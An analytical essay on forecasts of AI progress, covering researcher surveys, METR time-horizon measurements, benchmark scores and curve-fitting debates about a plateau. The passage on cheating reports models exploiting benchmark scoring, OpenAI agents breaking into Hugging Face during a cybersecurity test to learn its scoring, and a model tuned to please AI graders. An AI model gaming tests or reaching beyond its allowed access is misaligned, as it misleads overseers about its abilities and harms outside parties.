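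The early successes don't quite show that the dates for HLMI are too late as well, because HLMI requires AI to do every task, including the one that takes longest to achieve. In 2023, researchers predicted that AI would be able to wire a new house in 17 years. Solving every open problem in mathematics wouldn't bring that date forward unless AI also helped to design better robots. The early successes are better evidence about when to expect AGI that covers only mental work.

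### What the surveys imply for a plateau and for near-term AI

None of these surveys included a question about whether computing would stall. The closest was in 2023, when AI Impacts asked, for each of five inputs, how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of it. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, followed by less data or less funding, and that less progress in algorithms or fewer researchers would have slowed it least. The differences were modest, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

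Researchers therefore agree with Cegłowski that cheap computing matters, but nobody can tell how much they allowed for a slowdown in their forecasts. If most of them assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, a plateau would make their forecasts too early.

The surveys don't show that the field as a whole confidently dismisses near-term AI, at least when the question is about tasks. In 2023 the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty. Only about 15% of respondents put the twenty-year chance at 4% or lower, and about the same share put it at 75% or higher.

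A sceptic can fairly cite the question about occupations. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median chance given for full automation was zero within ten years and 2% within twenty. That is a confident dismissal, from the same population and in the same month as the answers about tasks. Anyone who relies on one set of answers, whether sceptic or believer, has to explain why the other doesn't count.

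These surveys can show that people who call human-level AI a fairy tale don't speak for AI researchers. They can't establish that it will arrive in 2042, or in any other year, because changing the format of the question can double the forecast time until it arrives. By the end of 2024, the forecast date for tasks was five years earlier than in 2023, and the date for occupations was 18 years earlier.

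## What measured AI progress shows, and how far it can be extended

Researchers' forecasts jumped after ChatGPT because AI had improved faster than they expected, and evaluators have since tried to measure that improvement directly. On almost every measure, AI kept improving through 2026 without levelling off. It is less clear how closely the measured tasks resemble ordinary work and how long the trend will last.

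### How METR measures a time horizon

A raw test score doesn't tell a reader how useful a model is, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

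Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is measured in the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

If *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has these chances:

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
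|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 50 minutes | 95% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 25% |
| 160 hours (about a month of work) | 9% |

A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can be relied on to finish two days of work. At 95% reliability, the same model can handle only tasks of under an hour.

### The series and its ceiling

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last value comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

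| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
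| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | – |

From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every 196 days. On the enlarged task set, they doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days from 2024 onward.

These rates depend on the choice of tasks. Changing the task set lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster. In March, METR (2026) also reported that correcting a modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

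Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a less obvious problem in the same 228 tasks. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes, whereas outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks rather than from faster improvement. But this can't explain the later growth between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, both beyond that range. The horizon grew twelvefold between them in under a year, doubling about every three months.

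The task set then had too few long tasks to measure newer models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling. METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In September, METR (2026) relied on five hand-picked tests to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

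On November 20 METR published results from a longer and more open-ended set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker where success takes judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

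### Two benchmarks and an index

Scores on ordinary benchmarks approach the maximum even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | 30% |
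| | September 2026 | 63% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 (launch) | about 5% |
| | September 2026 | 98% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. The two FrontierMath scores, reported in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43 between the two results.

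No score can exceed 100%, so progress on every benchmark has to flatten, whatever AI itself is doing. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking many benchmarks of different difficulty. It assigns each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and chooses them so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

fits all the known results as well as possible. When models reach the top of one benchmark, harder ones still separate them.

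On this index GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 (December 2024) 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 166. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch AI's version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

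The steady rise of the index and the exponential rise of time horizons are largely the same trend in different units. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the index doubles the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year doubles the horizon about every 4.3 months. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale has units that always represent the same amount of capability. If this is right, "exponential" and "levelling off" describe a particular measure of AI rather than AI itself.

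Progress inside Anthropic shows signs of a further speed-up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and reported on November 5 that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with the research and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains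 much of the acceleration.

### Results on real research work

Benchmarks tend to use well-defined tasks that a program can mark, and developers train models on similar tasks. Companies' records of their own work are a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
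|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models.

Naam had read OpenAI's first figures of this sort, for January to July, as flat. The new figures are clearly not flat, but he points out that reliability has hardly improved. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

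METR's logistic formula shows how both readings can be true. It takes two success rates to find the two unknowns, *h* and *β*, and OpenAI gives two for each month. Treating its groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale) gives:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness, *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

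The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks, but they still fail surprisingly often at short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported, but they agree with Naam's estimate.

Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't reflect weak AI performance. METR times capable programmers who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast, so a company's records would show less time for the same work. OpenAI's researchers may also have assigned harder jobs as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate progress. But neither effect easily explains a thirty- or fortyfold gap.

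Cheating makes benchmark results harder to trust. METR has had to remove or repair tasks that models could pass by exploiting the scoring. The most extreme case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, has a milder version of the same fault, so it will look better in tests than in office work. It beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it is very good at pleasing an AI grader and often misunderstands what the user wanted.

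### The S-curve that turned in June 2025

The evidence so far supports fast progress, though there are doubts about what exactly is improving. Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which has its inflection point in June 2025, also suggests that METR's own data might already show a slowdown.

An S-curve was fitted to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it is halfway to its ceiling, falls around June 2025. The best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implies that AI horizons would never get much beyond three and a half hours.

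Ge and colleagues reported these errors, in squared minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

The comparison that strongly favours the S-curve isn't like for like. The S-curve was fitted to minimise the squared error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise the error in the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a miss by a factor of two equally at 5 minutes and at 5 hours. Squaring the error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. If a curve predicts 150 minutes for a model measured at 173, the miss adds 529 to the total squared error. If it predicts nearly zero for GPT-4, which was measured at 5.4 minutes, the miss adds only 29. Such a fit almost ignores the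 first five years and follows the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in almost a straight line for nine months, much like the middle of an S-curve.

The bottom row of the table also shows that the errors depend on more than the shape of the curve. The two-part exponential model could match METR's curve almost exactly if its second part were set close to zero, yet its error is eight times as large. The difference must come mostly from Ge and colleagues fitting the model to the outcomes of individual tasks rather than to the horizons.

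A fairer test fits both curves the same way. METR's January table gives the original horizons of seven of the 15 models. An S-curve fitted to those seven by minimizing squared error in minutes also has its inflection point in June 2025 and levels off at about 210 minutes, with a mean squared error of about 60. An exponential fitted the same way has an error of about 80, with one fewer adjustable parameter. So most of the S-curve's advantage disappears, and the rest is far too small to decide between the two curves.

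Later models settled the matter for this particular curve. The table extends the two seven-model fits to the next three models in METR's series.

| Model | Measured | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.6 hours |

METR had published the first of these results a week before Ge and colleagues' paper, although its interval was wide enough to include their ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely above that ceiling. METR measured these models on the enlarged task set, which raised some horizons, but by no more than 55%. Raising the ceiling by that much gives about 5.4 hours, which is at the very bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and a third of Mythos's horizon. The exponential was also much too low. Cotra, who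 now works at METR, also forecast too little progress. In January she predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software "much too conservative".

### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for the slowdown. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

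horizon = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning at length, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to reason at length, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its inflection point in June 2026. Progress would then fade unless somebody found a third technology.

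They also proved a general result about such products. Suppose *k* S-curves, with inflection points evenly spaced *α* apart, multiply together. Between the first inflection point and the last, at time *x*, the product grows roughly as

exp(−(*α*/2)(*k* − *x*/*α*)²)

The relative growth rate is then about *k* − *x*/*α*, which falls steadily to zero as one technology after another is used up. Growth can only slow down in this simplified version, but METR found that it sped up in 2024. The fitted model allows a speed-up because the contribution from reasoning starts at zero and adds to existing capabilities.

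The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026. On that trend, the time horizon would have risen from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to about six hours by then. Opus 4.6 reached twice that in February, so this forecast was also too low, though its central idea could still be right with a later date.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what a model can do when it has to answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026. The estimate is imprecise because the model had almost reached the top of their test. But what they measure is close to what Ge and colleagues call base ability, so the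 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth in base ability was mostly over in 2024.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested every curve only on the data used to fit it, that their models had more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that the comparison of errors was "not fair" because the fitting methods differed. They left open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning would come, saying that only knowledge of the field could answer that. Their paper is a useful warning that a good exponential fit doesn't establish much, but it isn't good evidence that the slowdown had begun.

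### Alexander's rule for an unexplained trend

In his May 2026 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepted that AI progress must level off at some point. He objected that the existence of a limit doesn't tell us when progress will slow, and that forecasters keep predicting the slowdown will begin right as they are writing. He gave two examples besides AI. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off immediately in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to stop.

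He then asks sceptics either to explain what drives AI progress and calculate when it will run out, or to treat it as a mystery and apply Lindy's law, expecting it to last as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of growth from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two more years.

The figure follows from one assumption, that someone looking at a trend is equally likely to have arrived at any point in its life. Suppose that a fraction *u* of its life has passed after *T* years. The whole life is then *T*/*u*, and the trend lasts at least *s* years more only if *u* is less than *T*/(*T* + *s*). If every value of *u* is equally likely, this has probability *T*/(*T* + *s*), the usual form of Lindy's law. With *T* = 7 and *s* = 2 it is 7/9, so the chance of ending sooner is

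1 − 7/9 ≈ 22%

This is the Pareto distribution that Alexander mentions, and he admits he isn't sure what it means for AI. Other assumptions, none obviously worse, give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|
| Alexander's: began in 2019, any moment equally likely | 22% |
| Began in 2012, with the success of deep learning | 12.5% |
| Began in 2024, with the faster growth | 50% |
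| People notice a trend only in the second half of its life | 44% |
| Long-lived trends are rarer (Pareto exponent of 2, not 1) | 40% |
| Same risk every year, even odds of lasting seven more | 18% |

As with Moore's law, the start date matters most, and it depends on what counts as the trend. If the trend is the doubling every three or four months, it is about two years old and may well end soon. But the rule gives only the chance that a trend will change, and this one could return to the older doubling time of seven months rather than plateau.

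The fourth row is a more basic objection. Most people started asking how long AI progress would last after ChatGPT, when AI was already impressive, just as most people hear of a fad when it is near its peak. If AI is like a fad in this way, Alexander's figure is half what it should be. But a trend that attracts attention and money early, as AI has, could equally be in its first half, and then the chance of its ending within two years would be zero.

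The strongest reply is to take the first of his two options, because some of the causes of progress are known. Compute has grown mainly through spending, and spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for another seven years. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a second cause. It argues that horizons have grown unusually fast because developers were moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Developers can't keep doing this once that training takes up a sizable part of the budget, so the post expects slower growth from 2026 or 2027. The November figures don't show such a slowdown yet.

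Alexander grants that forecasters who model these causes expect the present pace to last only a few more years before it slows or AI's own research speeds it up. His rule is therefore best used for what nobody understands, chiefly how long researchers will keep finding better methods. It is a fair response to someone who says only that all exponentials end, but it doesn't answer someone who has calculated when the money will run out.

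### How far the trend reaches

AI that could do a month of skilled work (about 167 hours) is a common milestone in these forecasts. The dates below extend METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview and the horizons calculated above from OpenAI's records. For Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, they use Naam's value of four hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
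| METR's tasks, 50% success (16 hours, March 2026) | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success (4 hours, March 2026) | around the start of 2028 | spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's research, 50% success (2.2 hours, October 2026) | late 2028 | mid-2030 |
| OpenAI's research, 80% success (16 minutes, October 2026) | late 2029 | early 2032 |

A thirtyfold gap between benchmarks and real work amounts to five doublings, which at these rates would delay the projection by between twenty months and three years. Most of the dates in the table fall before or around the time when growth in spending is likely to slow, so even the lower starting points leave month-long tasks within reach by the early 2030s if horizons keep doubling.

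The last row depends on the biggest assumption. Between March and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew by only about a quarter, which implies a doubling time of a year and a half or more. At that pace, AI wouldn't do a month of research reliably until about 2041. Two success rates from one company can't establish such a slow trend, and a few more months of the same records could overturn it. But an employer needs reliability before leaving an AI alone with a long job, and reliability is the part of the trend with the least evidence.
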